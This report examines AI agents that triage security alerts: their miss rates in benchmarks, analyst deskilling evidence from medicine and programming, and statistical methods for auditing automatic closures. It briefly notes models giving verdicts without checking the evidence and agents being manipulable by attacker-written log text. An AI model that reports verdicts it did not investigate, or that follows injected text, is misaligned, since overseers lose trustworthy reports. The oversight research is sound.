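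AIDA may also have had an advantage, because Tsegai and colleagues adjusted its instructions using 170 alerts that were not in the test but came from the same attack scenario. Those instructions give specific advice on scanning and reconnaissance.

Counting missed alerts is also a poor way to measure how many attacks a SOC would miss. A search for hidden directories produced 126 of the attack alerts, and a scan for weaknesses in WordPress, the website software, produced 94. Direct-Prompt escalated 86 of the 126 and 47 of the 94. An analyst who receives one alert from a scan can find the others, so a SOC using Direct-Prompt would have learned of both scans despite the 40.4% miss rate. The most dangerous step, in which the attacker gained higher privileges on a machine, produced only two alerts, and AIDA missed one. AIDA also missed all three alerts from another scan. These numbers are too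 small to give a rate, but a SOC would care more about the privilege alert than about dozens of scan alerts.

Some misses may be unavoidable when an agent has only the logs. Three of AIDA's seven misses involved log lines identical to harmless ones except for the time and a process number.

A second scenario is a better test, with attacks making up 6% of alerts and covering a wider range, including password cracking and data theft. AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and raised 2 false alarms among 317 harmless ones. With so few attack alerts, its true sensitivity there could be from about 76% to 99%. The paper gives no results for the five ordinary approaches on this scenario, so it does not show how much AIDA improved on them.

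### The Oslo study: letting the agent be uncertain

The ALERT-BENCH agents had to either close or escalate each alert. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) allowed a third verdict, "uncertain". The researchers invented an alert whose only text was "Suspicious behaviour" and gave it to four small or older models. Each model handled it 100 times with logs from a web server under attack and 100 times with logs from a quiet period.

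In the bare version, the model received the alert and a summary of network-detection logs. In the structured workflow, it first chose from a set of prepared searches, with the option of writing one database query, and searched other logs for keywords. A second call to the model summarised the findings, and a third either gave the verdict or triggered one more round. The table lists the bare model's results first and the workflow's second. The remaining verdicts were "uncertain", except in two harmless runs that the workflow wrongly flagged, one with Claude 3 Haiku and one with Qwen3 30B.

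| Model | Attack runs flagged | Attack runs closed as benign | Harmless runs closed as benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0%, then 94% | 1%, then 0% | 14%, then 89% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0%, then 81% | 100%, then 4% | 100%, then 52% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0%, then 100% | 0%, then 0% | 0%, then 0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0%, then 95% | 35%, then 3% | 63%, then 85% |

No bare model ever flagged the attack. Eilertsen and colleagues say the models wrongly classified it as benign in these runs, but their results show that three of the four mostly answered "uncertain". That answer was sensible because the strongest evidence, a series of 286 failed logins for one user, was in a separate log that the workflow searched.

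If a SOC sends every uncertain case to an analyst, GPT-5-mini without the workflow misses no attacks but saves analysts no work. With the workflow, it gives confident verdicts on attacks but still closes no harmless alerts. Claude 3 Haiku gains the most from the workflow, closing 89% of harmless runs and none of the attack runs with it. An "uncertain" verdict can therefore keep an agent from treating missing evidence as proof that an alert is harmless, but it is useful only if the agent can also resolve most harmless alerts.

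These percentages measure how consistently a model handles one attack, not how many different attacks it would catch. The logs also come from an earlier version of the dataset behind ALERT-BENCH, so the two studies are less independent than they appear.

### Results with newer models

GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and later models investigate more persistently. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models questions about security incidents. GPT-4o gave up on 25.8% of them, compared with 1.6% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.4% for GPT-5. The two newer models still answered 11% and 15% wrongly. They also did well at alert triage, but the researchers supplied the relevant file of network traffic with each alert, so the test covered whether an agent would misread the evidence, not whether it would miss an attack by searching in the wrong place.

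When researchers supply the evidence, some models flag far too much harmless activity. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on logs from a US defence research programme. All five models identified all five attacks in the alert-triage task, but GPT-5 also flagged 12 of 145 harmless portions of log, and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 116. Flagging any portion of an attack's logs counted as identifying the attack, so models that flagged more had an advantage in detecting attacks. On a separate set of logs, GPT-5 mini missed three of five attacks but raised no false alarms.

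Amazon Web Services tested its own agent, which had to search for evidence, on 794 simulated cloud incidents. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent missed 14 of 475 attacks, or 2.9%, and flagged 85 of 319 harmless cases, or 27%. (The paper's breakdown by type of attack implies about 100 false alarms instead of 85.) The paper estimates from operational data that tier 2 analysts miss 10–15% of attacks and wrongly flag 20–30% of harmless cases. The analysts did not work on the same cases, so this comparison is loose, but it suggests that an agent does not necessarily miss far more attacks than people do. In an ordinary queue, the agent's false-alarm rate would produce more than 26,000 false alarms per 100,000 alerts, which would make it unusable. However, the researchers designed the harmless cases to look suspicious, and routine alerts should be easier to close.

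*LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, 2026), published in November, presents a benchmark from the company Legion Security that tests the most recent models on 74 attack scenarios in simulated companies. Agents built on GPT-5.5 found 82–88% of the internet addresses, domains and similar traces that belonged to the attacks. But only 61–72% of the traces they reported came from the attacks, so an analyst who blocked everything on the list would also block innocent parties. Agents using GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 also made many errors. The GPT-5.5 agents did worst on slow attacks and on theft by employees with valid logins. In an invoice fraud spread over weeks, they made only 38–75% of the expected findings, often because they noticed the first suspicious event but did not follow what came later.

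Every LEGION case is a real attack that the agent is told to investigate, so nobody can calculate a wrong-closure rate from it. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) tested whether models could find attacks in raw Windows logs without a starting alert. According to Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs*, none of 11 frontier models found more than half the attack activity in every category. Hunting without an alert is harder than triage, so this result is weak evidence about closures. None of these tests measures how often the newest models would close a real attack if they started from one alert and chose their own searches.

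### What the supervisor would have seen

Direct-Prompt escalated 135 alerts, of which 134 came from the attack, but it closed another 91 attack alerts. A supervisor who read only the escalations would have found one mistake and concluded that the agent was about 99% accurate. AIDA made 12 mistakes in 230 escalations, so it would have looked worse to that supervisor, although it missed 84 fewer attack alerts.

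The supervisor could read the closures too, but analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial accepted nearly half of the false "harmless" labels they saw. Checking how the agent reached its verdict may work better than judging whether the verdict sounds right. Elastic, which tests models for its own security agent, warns that some give a verdict on a suspicious file without looking the file up. Its evaluation caps such answers at 6 points out of 10, however plausible they are. Ordinary software can make the same check on a live system by comparing the verdict with the record of the agent's searches.

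A SOC could use that record to enforce an asymmetric rule, such as barring an agent from closing an alert when every search came back empty. Across the five ordinary approaches in ALERT-BENCH, such closures made up about a fifth of all closures but about a third of the misses. Sending them all to analysts would create a lot of work, because a queue of 100,000 alerts could produce around 18,000 of them. A more practical rule would make the agent search again with a wider time window or a different identifier, and involve an analyst only if that search also finds nothing.

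The other two-thirds of the misses followed investigations that did find records, so a check for empty searches would not catch them. The records are also not always trustworthy, because attackers can write some of the text that an agent reads, and Eilertsen and colleagues warn that language models are vulnerable to manipulation. Finding these misses still requires investigating a sample of closed alerts again from scratch.

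## Whether analysts lose skill: evidence from SOCs, medicine and programming

An analyst needs manual triage skills to reinvestigate a closed alert from scratch, and automation leaves fewer chances to practise them. A search found no published study that tested SOC analysts' unaided skill before and after their SOC automated triage. The evidence from SOCs is mostly surveys and forecasts. Studies in medicine and programming have measured unaided skill, with mixed results. Experienced doctors in Poland found growths in fewer patients when working without AI after their clinics introduced it, while doctors in Norway showed no clear change. Programmers who learned a new tool with AI understood the tool less well than those who learned it without AI.

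### How a SOC could lose skill

Experienced analysts may get worse at work they used to do well. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, calls this deskilling. A SOC could detect it by testing the same analysts unaided before and after introducing an agent.

Beginners who train with an agent may never acquire the skill. Testing them before and after would not reveal this, because they could improve while still learning much less than they would have by hand. The SOC would have to compare them with beginners who trained without the agent. Its ordinary records are unlikely to help. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that data on AI adoption show how people use existing skills far more readily than whether they are forming new ones. For example, a junior analyst who handles 50 alerts a day with an agent looks productive even if they could not handle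 any of them alone.

A team can also lose skill through turnover, even if nobody on it gets worse. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge warned that automated systems depended on the skills of former manual operators, "which later generations of operators cannot be expected to have". *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) applies this warning to entry-level security jobs. *‘Give Me Structure’* (Kersten, Mulders and colleagues, 2023) describes a Dutch SOC that hires students as tier 1 analysts for four to six months at a time. Within a year of introducing an agent, a SOC like that could have replaced its whole tier 1 team with new students. If it then switched the agent off, it would not get the earlier analysts or their unwritten knowledge back. *AI Debris* (2026) describes this problem for failed AI systems in general.

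### What people in SOCs report and expect

Swimlane, which sells security automation, surveyed 500 security staff and leaders at US and British organisations that already used AI. Of those surveyed, 24% said AI had limited their ability to build skills, while 92% were confident they could identify an incorrect or incomplete recommendation (Muncaster, 2026, *AI Boosts SOC Analyst Capacity but Limits Skill Development*).

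Neither figure measures skill. The 24% could be too low, because analysts who have never investigated an alert by hand may not know what they have failed to learn, or too high, because people may regret losing practice that was teaching them little. The survey also left out anyone who could not get a SOC job because an agent now does the junior work.

The 92% is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's phishing trial, in which analysts accepted the agent's verdict on 46% of the attacks it had wrongly labelled harmless. Perhaps Swimlane's respondents were thinking of obvious errors, such as an invented domain name. Over-reliance on AI was still their top concern, as it was for the practitioners whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed.

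Job satisfaction is also a weak indicator of skill, so a manager who asks only whether analysts like the new tools won't learn which of them feel held back. Zorz (2026) reports in *Many expect AI in the SOC to make entry jobs harder to get* that 91% of those who said AI had held back their skills found their work more satisfying with it, compared with 92% of those who said AI had helped them learn.

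Nearly half of respondents (47%) expected AI to make it harder to enter the profession. Of all respondents, 37% expected higher requirements for entry-level jobs and 10% expected fewer chances for junior analysts to gain experience. *Security Skills Gap to Leave One-Third of Senior Roles Vacant by 2028*, by D'Hoinne and Shoard for the research and advisory firm Gartner, forecasts that by that year a third of senior security operations roles will have stayed vacant for more than a year.

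D'Hoinne and Shoard, both Gartner analysts, reason that automation may drastically reduce the need for junior staff, so fewer people will gain the experience that senior jobs require. Each step is plausible, but D'Hoinne and Shoard give no data or method for the figure of one-third. Even if the forecast proves accurate, it will not by itself show that automation caused the shortage, because low pay or growing demand could also leave jobs vacant for long periods.

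### Could automation help analysts grow?

Automation could also help analysts gain skill, because much manual triage is dull and teaches little. Sundaramurthy and colleagues (2015) developed this argument in *A Human Capital Model for Mitigating Security Analyst Burnout*, based on six months of fieldwork in a corporate SOC. In their model, managers give skilled analysts more freedom, which makes room for creative work that helps them gain further skill. Repetitive alerts can turn this cycle into a decline, leaving analysts no time to learn anything new until they eventually burn out. Automating the repetitive work could reverse that decline.

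Some survey results are consistent with this. In Swimlane's sample, 35% said they had more time to investigate complex threats. Muncaster also cites a 2025 report by the vendor Abnormal AI, in which 44% of SOCs planned to move tier 1 analysts into more senior roles and 73% of analysts said manual or reactive tasks were stalling their careers.

Kersten and colleagues describe SOCs where tier 1 analysts already follow a fixed algorithm for each type of alert, and cite research suggesting that analysts do better when they train on a wide variety of threats. The analysts in those SOCs have little skill to lose from automation and could learn a good deal from more difficult work.

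The effect on skill depends mainly on which part of the work the SOC automates. A playbook that looks up addresses removes tedious copying and leaves the analyst to interpret the results. A triage agent also does the interpretation, which is the part most likely to build skill. If the analyst then approves verdicts all day, the job could be duller than before. Even routine cases have some value for beginners. Zorz points out that analysts learn what normal activity looks like by working through the same lure or malware pattern dozens of times. The fiftieth case probably teaches much less than the fifth, so a SOC might give each new analyst a few dozen cases of each kind before automating the rest.

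### Correct verdicts with poor explanations

*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) shows why counting correct verdicts could be a misleading way for a SOC to test its analysts. In April 2025, the researchers gave 12 analysts at a SOC in the German-speaking region six cases drawn from that SOC's past alerts. The analysts had 30 minutes and their usual tools. For each case, they had to decide whether the alarm was true or false and explain why in their own words. The SOC had no AI systems in operation, and the researchers banned AI during the exercise.

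| Case | Correct answer | Correct verdicts (of 12) | Valid explanations (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled scan for vulnerabilities | False alarm | 12 | 8 |
| Developers' traffic, allowed by a firewall rule | False alarm | 11 | 1 |
| Blocked contact with an attacker's server | True alarm | 9 | 5 |
| Windows connection check | False alarm | 9 | 2 |
| Repeated Wi-Fi transmissions | False alarm | 9 | 3 |
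| Malicious script, already in quarantine | True alarm | 10 | 4 |

The analysts gave the correct verdict in 60 of 72 decisions, or 83%, but both the correct verdict and a valid explanation in only 22, or 31%. (The breakdown by case adds up to 23. The paper's abstract gives 39%, which counts only correct verdicts that came with some explanation.)

Eleven analysts correctly called the developers' traffic a false alarm, but only one could explain why, and some said it just felt normal. That instinct works well when attacks look different from everyday traffic, but it gives little protection against an intruder who uses a developer's machine. Automation could therefore erode analysts' understanding for a long time while their accuracy on familiar alerts stayed at 83%. An analyst with no understanding could have scored 67% on this test by calling every alarm false, but would have missed both attacks.

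Analysts who cannot explain why a type of traffic is normally harmless also have trouble supervising an agent. If the agent closes an alert for a plausible but wrong reason, they have no explanation of their own to compare it with.

Explanations are an imperfect measure too. The analysts had about five minutes per case, and some may have understood more than they wrote. Kersten and colleagues cite earlier fieldwork in which analysts often could not put the reasons for their decisions into words. Graders also rejected explanations that merely repeated the alert's text, which a busy analyst might consider sufficient. The graders initially agreed on 82% of ratings and settled the rest by discussion. The answer key may also be wrong about the Windows connection check, which was a true alarm according to a footnote, because that machine should never have produced the traffic. If the footnote is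 right, only 54 of the 72 verdicts (75%) were correct.

Neither experience nor confidence predicted good explanations. An analyst with more than ten years in IT gave some of the weakest explanations, just as years of experience made little difference to tickets in the Oak Ridge test. Another analyst finished in 18 minutes and expressed high confidence, despite not having looked at details such as addresses and domains. The three best analysts compared several fields in the logs, checked them against the SOC's list of its machines and searched for related patterns.

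The SOC did not use AI, so AI cannot have caused these gaps. If a manager gave the same exercise a year after introducing an agent, without having tested analysts beforehand, they could easily blame the agent for weaknesses that were already there.

### Polyp detection before and after AI

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) identifies colonoscopy research as the clinical evidence closest to showing whether people lose the ability to check for themselves. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for polyps in the bowel. Some polyps are adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI software marks possible polyps on the screen during the examination.

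*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish clinics that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The clinics then used it on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

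Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, working without AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained significant after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the software may become less motivated and focused when they work without it.

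Several features of the data suggest other explanations. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The clinics carried out 74% more of the study's examinations after the introduction than before, so both the mix of patients and the doctors' workload may have changed. The researchers had no data on how long each doctor spent looking for polyps, so they could not check whether the doctors had started to hurry.

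Examinations with AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the earlier rate without AI. Across all examinations after AI was introduced, the rate was about 24%. We would expect this drop if the later patients had fewer adenomas, but it could also happen if the doctors had become less careful and the software made up for only part of the loss.

The fall was also uneven. Among the 14 male doctors, the rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could easily be due to chance. Among the five female doctors, it fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The clinic with the highest initial rate had the largest fall. People who do unusually well in one period often do less well in the next by chance, which could account for some of the change.

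*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises further criticism published in response. Critics find a real loss of skill hard to reconcile with the fact that the average number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly (it went from 0.54 to 0.43) and the number of advanced adenomas barely changed. The first result is weak evidence against a loss, since the 20% fall is in the expected direction and the study may have been too small to confirm it. The second is more reassuring for patients, because advanced adenomas are more dangerous.

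*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study. A later trial in Norway found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

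| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. Once they stopped, their rate no longer differed significantly from its starting level, and the remaining gain almost disappeared after adjustment for which doctor performed each examination. The experienced doctors' rate hardly changed at any stage.

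The two studies conflict less than they seem to. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the interval includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The studies also measured different things, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegians had stopped altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once people work alone again. That would be of little help to a SOC whose agent goes offline for a day, because its analysts would be in the Polish doctors' position and would not have weeks to recover.

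The Norwegian trial also leaves open whether AI slowed the beginners' learning, because it had no comparison group that trained without AI. The beginners' rate was not significantly better in the last phase, an average of 17 months after their first examination in the study, though some of them performed fewer than 20 examinations in that phase. They may have reached a plateau before the trial began, as other research on trainees suggests, or they may have learned less because of the software.

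### Learning a programming library with AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, did have such a comparison group. They randomly divided 52 programmers into two equal groups and gave them up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used. Only one group could ask an assistant based on GPT-4o, which was able to write the full solution. Both groups then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

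Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows* reports that programmers who used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, while those without it averaged 67%. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in a hundred. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the AI. The gap was widest on quiz questions about finding and diagnosing errors. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them how.

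Anthropic, which sells AI models and whose fellowship programme hosted the research, presents this as a problem for oversight, because people need these skills to catch an AI system's mistakes. How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and identified six patterns:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
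|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% |
| Had it do everything | 4 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed the work over | 4 | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, slightly better than the group without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. The programmers chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious or capable ones may have asked better questions and would have scored well anyway. An experiment would have to assign people to each pattern at random to show whether a SOC can prevent skill loss by telling analysts to ask for explanations.

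Participants took the quiz straight after the tasks, so the experiment does not show whether the gap would last. The group without AI might have forgotten more by the following week, or the AI group might have caught up as they used the library in real work. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* therefore treats the result as evidence about forming a skill, not about long-term decline. Most participants had at least seven years' programming experience, so the result applies to skilled people learning something new and may not hold for beginners.

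If a SOC tests analysts without AI, some may use it anyway, as participants did in the pilot studies. In the first pilot, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it. After a stricter warning, about 25% still did. The researchers eventually changed platforms and used screen recordings to check compliance.

### How closely triage resembles these tasks

| | Colonoscopy | Learning a library | Alert triage |
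|---|---|---|---|
| The machine's part | Marks suspicious spots while the doctor examines the patient | Explains or writes code on request | Gathers evidence and gives a verdict, and may close the alert |
| How common the target is | An adenoma found in about one patient in four | Errors are common while people learn | Often fewer than one alert in 500 is an attack |
| Whether people learn of mistakes | Rarely, if they miss a polyp | Usually, because faulty code often fails | Rarely, if they miss an attack |
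| Whether the target changes | Very little | With new versions | Constantly, as attackers adapt |

Colonoscopy resembles triage with an assistant because an expert examines every case, a machine points to suspicious ones, and missed cases stay hidden. It is much less like automatic closure, because the doctor still handles the camera and inspects the whole bowel even when the software is on. An analyst whose agent closes 98% of alerts gets no practice on those alerts, so the loss of skill could be larger than any found in the colonoscopy studies.

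The programming tasks require thinking closer to that used in triage. A programmer working out why code fails and an analyst working out why a log entry looks odd both form a guess and look for evidence against it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites aviation research in which automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to diagnose failures and decide what to do next. Triage is almost entirely diagnosis and decision, so skill loss seems more likely there than in a job that depends on practised hand movements.

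A SOC that automates triage may lose less learning than the programming quiz results suggest. Faulty code often fails within seconds, so people learn a lot by programming without AI. Manual triage offers little feedback of this kind, so analysts may learn much less per hour from it. But attackers keep changing their methods, so analysts who stop practising may fall behind even if they forget nothing.

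A direct test would be better than any of these comparisons. Several SOCs could give their analysts the same kind of unaided exercise before introducing an agent and six months later, grade explanations as well as verdicts, and compare the results with SOCs that had not yet introduced one. Detecting a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70% would take about 290 judgements of real attacks per group in each round, even if every judgement were independent. Each analyst in a team of ten would have to judge 29 attacks per round, which is a lot for one team but feasible if several teams share the work. Such studies are rare. Of the 55 papers with user studies that Moosmann and colleagues reviewed, only seven reported practical exercises.

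### Support that leaves the reasoning to analysts

Software and procedures can also help analysts investigate without giving them a verdict. Kersten and colleagues worked with three senior analysts at the Dutch SOC to develop a procedure for investigating network alerts. It has 13 steps in four stages:

1. **Relevance.** The analyst checks how specific and how recent the detection rule is, and whether the SOC has agreed to monitor the affected system.
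2. **Other alerts.** The analyst looks at how often the same alert has appeared before, and at other alerts involving the same machines around that time.
3. **Context.** The analyst examines the related logs and traffic, finds out what kind of machine is involved, and checks whether its behaviour changed afterwards.
4. **Evidence of an attack.** The analyst identifies the suspected attack and attacker, looks for signs that it succeeded, and considers how much it would matter to the customer.

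Unlike a playbook with a speed limit or a score, the procedure sets no thresholds. The analyst decides whether the evidence justifies escalation.

Ten junior analysts tested the procedure, five using it and five working as they normally would. Each classified 80 alerts from a shared set of 200, which included 22 from simulated attacks. Those using the procedure judged 39 of 44 attack alerts correctly (88.6%), compared with 29 of 44 (65.9%) for the others. On the harmless alerts that the researchers graded, both groups were right 94.6% of the time. The procedure appears to have cut misses by two-thirds without adding false alarms, although the group using it escalated somewhat more alerts across the full set.

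The effect is large, but the experiment was very small. Two of the five analysts without the procedure did about as well as those with it, and the other three account for most of the difference. If each analyst is treated as one observation, chance would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time. The researchers gave the procedure to the first five recruits and not the next five, rather than assigning people at random, so the first group may have been better already. That group also received extra training and had to record a finding for every step, either of which could have helped without the procedure. A tier 2 analyst from the SOC, apparently the one who drafted the procedure, decided which answers were correct.

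The experiment did not test whether the analysts had learned anything they could use later without the worksheet. It is still encouraging, because the procedure made them compare several sources before deciding, as the best performers in Moosmann and colleagues' study did unprompted.

In a second study, *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process*, Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025) asked five junior analysts at the SOC to think aloud during 400 investigations for which they were given no structure. The analysts often relied on assumptions without considering all the relevant evidence, and they moved between parts of the SIEM in no consistent order.

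The researchers then used the four stages to build a support system into the SIEM, and tested it with four other analysts in 36 investigations. For alerts from real attacks, analysts with the system gathered all the relevant information in significantly fewer actions. Analysts can still reach the wrong verdict with the right evidence, and nine investigations per person are far too few to measure a change in missed attacks. But the design avoids one weakness of a triage agent, because analysts still have to reach a conclusion themselves and so keep practising.

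A SOC could combine this kind of support with short exercises in which analysts explain old cases, as Moosmann and colleagues recommend. Some of their participants said they had learned something from the exercise, though it lasted only half an hour. Managers would have to set aside time for the exercises and keep the support system up to date. The tools that Sundaramurthy and colleagues built during fieldwork in SOCs fell out of use after the researchers left.

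## Measuring what automatic closure has missed: a worked example

Suppose a SOC's software closes 9,000 alerts a day without human review. To find out how many came from real attacks, the SOC can investigate a random sample of the closed alerts, or plant test attacks and count how many the software escalates. A random sample covers every kind of attack that raises an alert, but it takes thousands of reviews to be informative. Planted attacks need only a few dozen tests, but they cover only the kinds of attack that someone thought to plant. Government guidance recommends planted attacks but not sampling. The EU's rules on human oversight of AI probably do not cover most triage tools.

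### What a clean sample shows

If a share *p* of the closed alerts come from attacks, the chance that *n* randomly chosen ones are all harmless is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual convention is to rule out any value of *p* that would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. The highest value that survives is the one for which

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

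*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to the invented SOC, counting each attack alert as a separate attack.

| Reviews, all clean | Upper limit on the share of attacks | Possible missed attacks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 90 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.9 |

These figures are upper limits rather than estimates. After 300 clean reviews, the SOC may be missing no attacks at all, but it cannot confidently rule out missing 80 a day.

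The SOC could review 100 closures a day for 30 days instead of taking them all from one day. The result would then describe the average for that month. At ten minutes each, the reviews would occupy two analysts full time.

The limit applies to the closed alerts, so to get a miss rate the SOC also needs the number of attacks among the escalated alerts. Suppose its analysts confirm 20 of these a day. If the software also closed nine attacks a day, it would be missing 9 of every 29, or 31%. If it closed 90 a day, the miss rate would be 82%. To show that the miss rate is no higher than 5%, the SOC would have to show that the software closes no more than about one attack a day. That would take reviewing nearly 26,000 closed alerts without finding an attack, which is more than two years' work for one analyst.

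If the sample contains an attack, the SOC can still calculate a limit. With one attack in 3,000 reviews, the estimate is about three misses a day, and the limit rises from 9 to about 14. The 3 in the rule becomes 4.7 after one attack and 6.3 after two. The SOC can also search for other alerts that the software closed for the same reason, which may be more useful than the estimate.

All of this requires a random sample. The rule fails if analysts pick the closures that look interesting or skip the ones whose logs are hard to retrieve. Delay can cause the same problem if logs are deleted before the review. As a starting point, the Australian Cyber Security Centre suggests keeping security logs for at least a year, and 90 days for logs that only provide context. A SOC that follows this advice should review its sample within three months, while an analyst can still see what else was happening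 at the time.

### When reviewers miss attacks too

The rule of three assumes that a reviewer recognises every attack in the sample. If reviewers recognise only a share *s* of them, each review finds an attack with probability *p* × *s*, and the limit on *p* becomes 3/(*n* × *s*).

In Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts caught 54% of the wrongly labelled attacks when they could see the agent's verdict, and analysts working without the agent caught 83%. At those rates, setting an upper limit of one missed attack per thousand closures requires about 5,600 reviews that find no attack if the verdict is shown, or 3,600 if it is hidden. Hiding the verdict therefore saves about 1,900 reviews, or more than 320 hours at ten minutes each.

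The real saving would be smaller, because analysts who couldn't see the verdict also flagged more harmless emails (35%, compared with 14%). At those rates, hiding the verdict would produce nearly 500 more false flags over the whole exercise, and a colleague would have to settle each one. Hiding the verdict would still save time if settling a flag took less than about 40 minutes. If reviews without the verdict also took a third longer, as they did in the trial, that limit would fall to about 15 minutes.

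Showing the verdict can also make the SOC overconfident. If a manager assumes that reviewers catch 83% of attacks when they really catch 54%, the manager will conclude from 3,600 clean reviews that at most 9 attacks a day are missed, when the correct limit is 14. The true catch rate could be as low as 41%, and the SOC would then need about 7,400 clean reviews to support the limit of 9. Because of the prevalence effect, reviewers would probably catch an even smaller share of attacks among ordinary closed alerts.

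Analysts can infer the agent's verdict from its summary, its choice of evidence or the alert's closed status, so a SOC has to hide these as well as the word "harmless". One solution is to return the sampled alerts, unmarked, to the ordinary queue among the alerts that the software escalated. Analysts then investigate them from the logs like any other alert, without knowing which ones belong to the audit. However, 100 extra alerts a day could delay work on real escalations.

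### Planting attacks

A SOC that plants its own attacks knows which alerts the software should escalate, so it can measure sensitivity directly. If the planted attacks raise 50 alerts and the software escalates 45, the measured sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% interval of roughly 78% to 97%. If the software escalated all of 60 planted attacks, its miss rate would be no more than 5%, with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. Random sampling needed nearly 26,000 reviews to establish the same limit.

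The result holds only for the kinds of attack that the SOC planted. If these make up half of the real attacks, and the software catches 90% of them but only 40% of the rest, its overall sensitivity is 65%. Testing the same technique repeatedly can also make a result look more certain than it is. Suppose the 50 alerts came from ten techniques, tried five times each, and all five misses involved the same technique. The SOC has learned that its software handles nine techniques and fails at one. The interval of 78% to 97% is very little help in predicting how the software would do on an eleventh.

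The best-developed method for planting attacks comes from Eindhoven University of Technology, where Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues (2020), in *SAIBERSOC*, borrowed the idea from the LIGO observatory. LIGO looks for gravitational waves, which are rare and unpredictable, and its scientists test their detection procedure by injecting artificial signals. The Eindhoven software does the same with attacks:

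1. It keeps a library of recorded network traffic from separate stages of an attack, such as scanning for targets or exploiting a weakness.
2. It joins recordings into a complete attack and changes the internet addresses to fit the network that the SOC monitors.
3. It plays the attack into the SOC's sensors, either on the live network or on a separate copy, at a time the analysts do not know.
4. It compares the analysts' report with the known addresses of the attacker and victim.

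The researchers tried the method on 124 students, who worked in 63 groups and had 50 minutes to find two attacks hidden in recorded university traffic. Half the groups used a system with its default detection rules. The other half used the same system without 2,753 rules that were irrelevant to this university and to both attacks, such as rules about chat software. The experiment tested whether the method could detect the effect of such a small change.

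| | Default rules (32 groups) | Fewer irrelevant rules (31 groups) |
|---|---|---|
| Reported the first attack (Mirai, several urgent alerts) | 10 | 12 |
| Reported the second attack (Exim, one urgent alert) | 9 | 17 |
| Reported at least one | 57% | 71% |

The difference for the Exim attack was statistically significant, but the difference in reporting at least one attack was not. Overall, the groups found only 38% of the planted attacks, even though the researchers had told them to expect at least one and offered exam credit for finding it. The difficulty of a test is also hard to predict. Rosso and colleagues considered Exim the more advanced attack because it raised fewer alerts, but slightly more groups reported it.

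The participants were students with half an hour's training, so their scores don't show how well professionals would do. Also, no software closed alerts before the students saw them. The experiment supports using the method to compare two versions of a SOC, and a manager could use it to compare the same SOC before and after introducing a triage agent.

It also exposed a problem with automatic scoring. Some groups reported addresses that differed slightly from the correct ones, probably because of typing errors, and the scoring counted these as misses. A SOC that scores its own tests should have someone read the answers that were almost correct.

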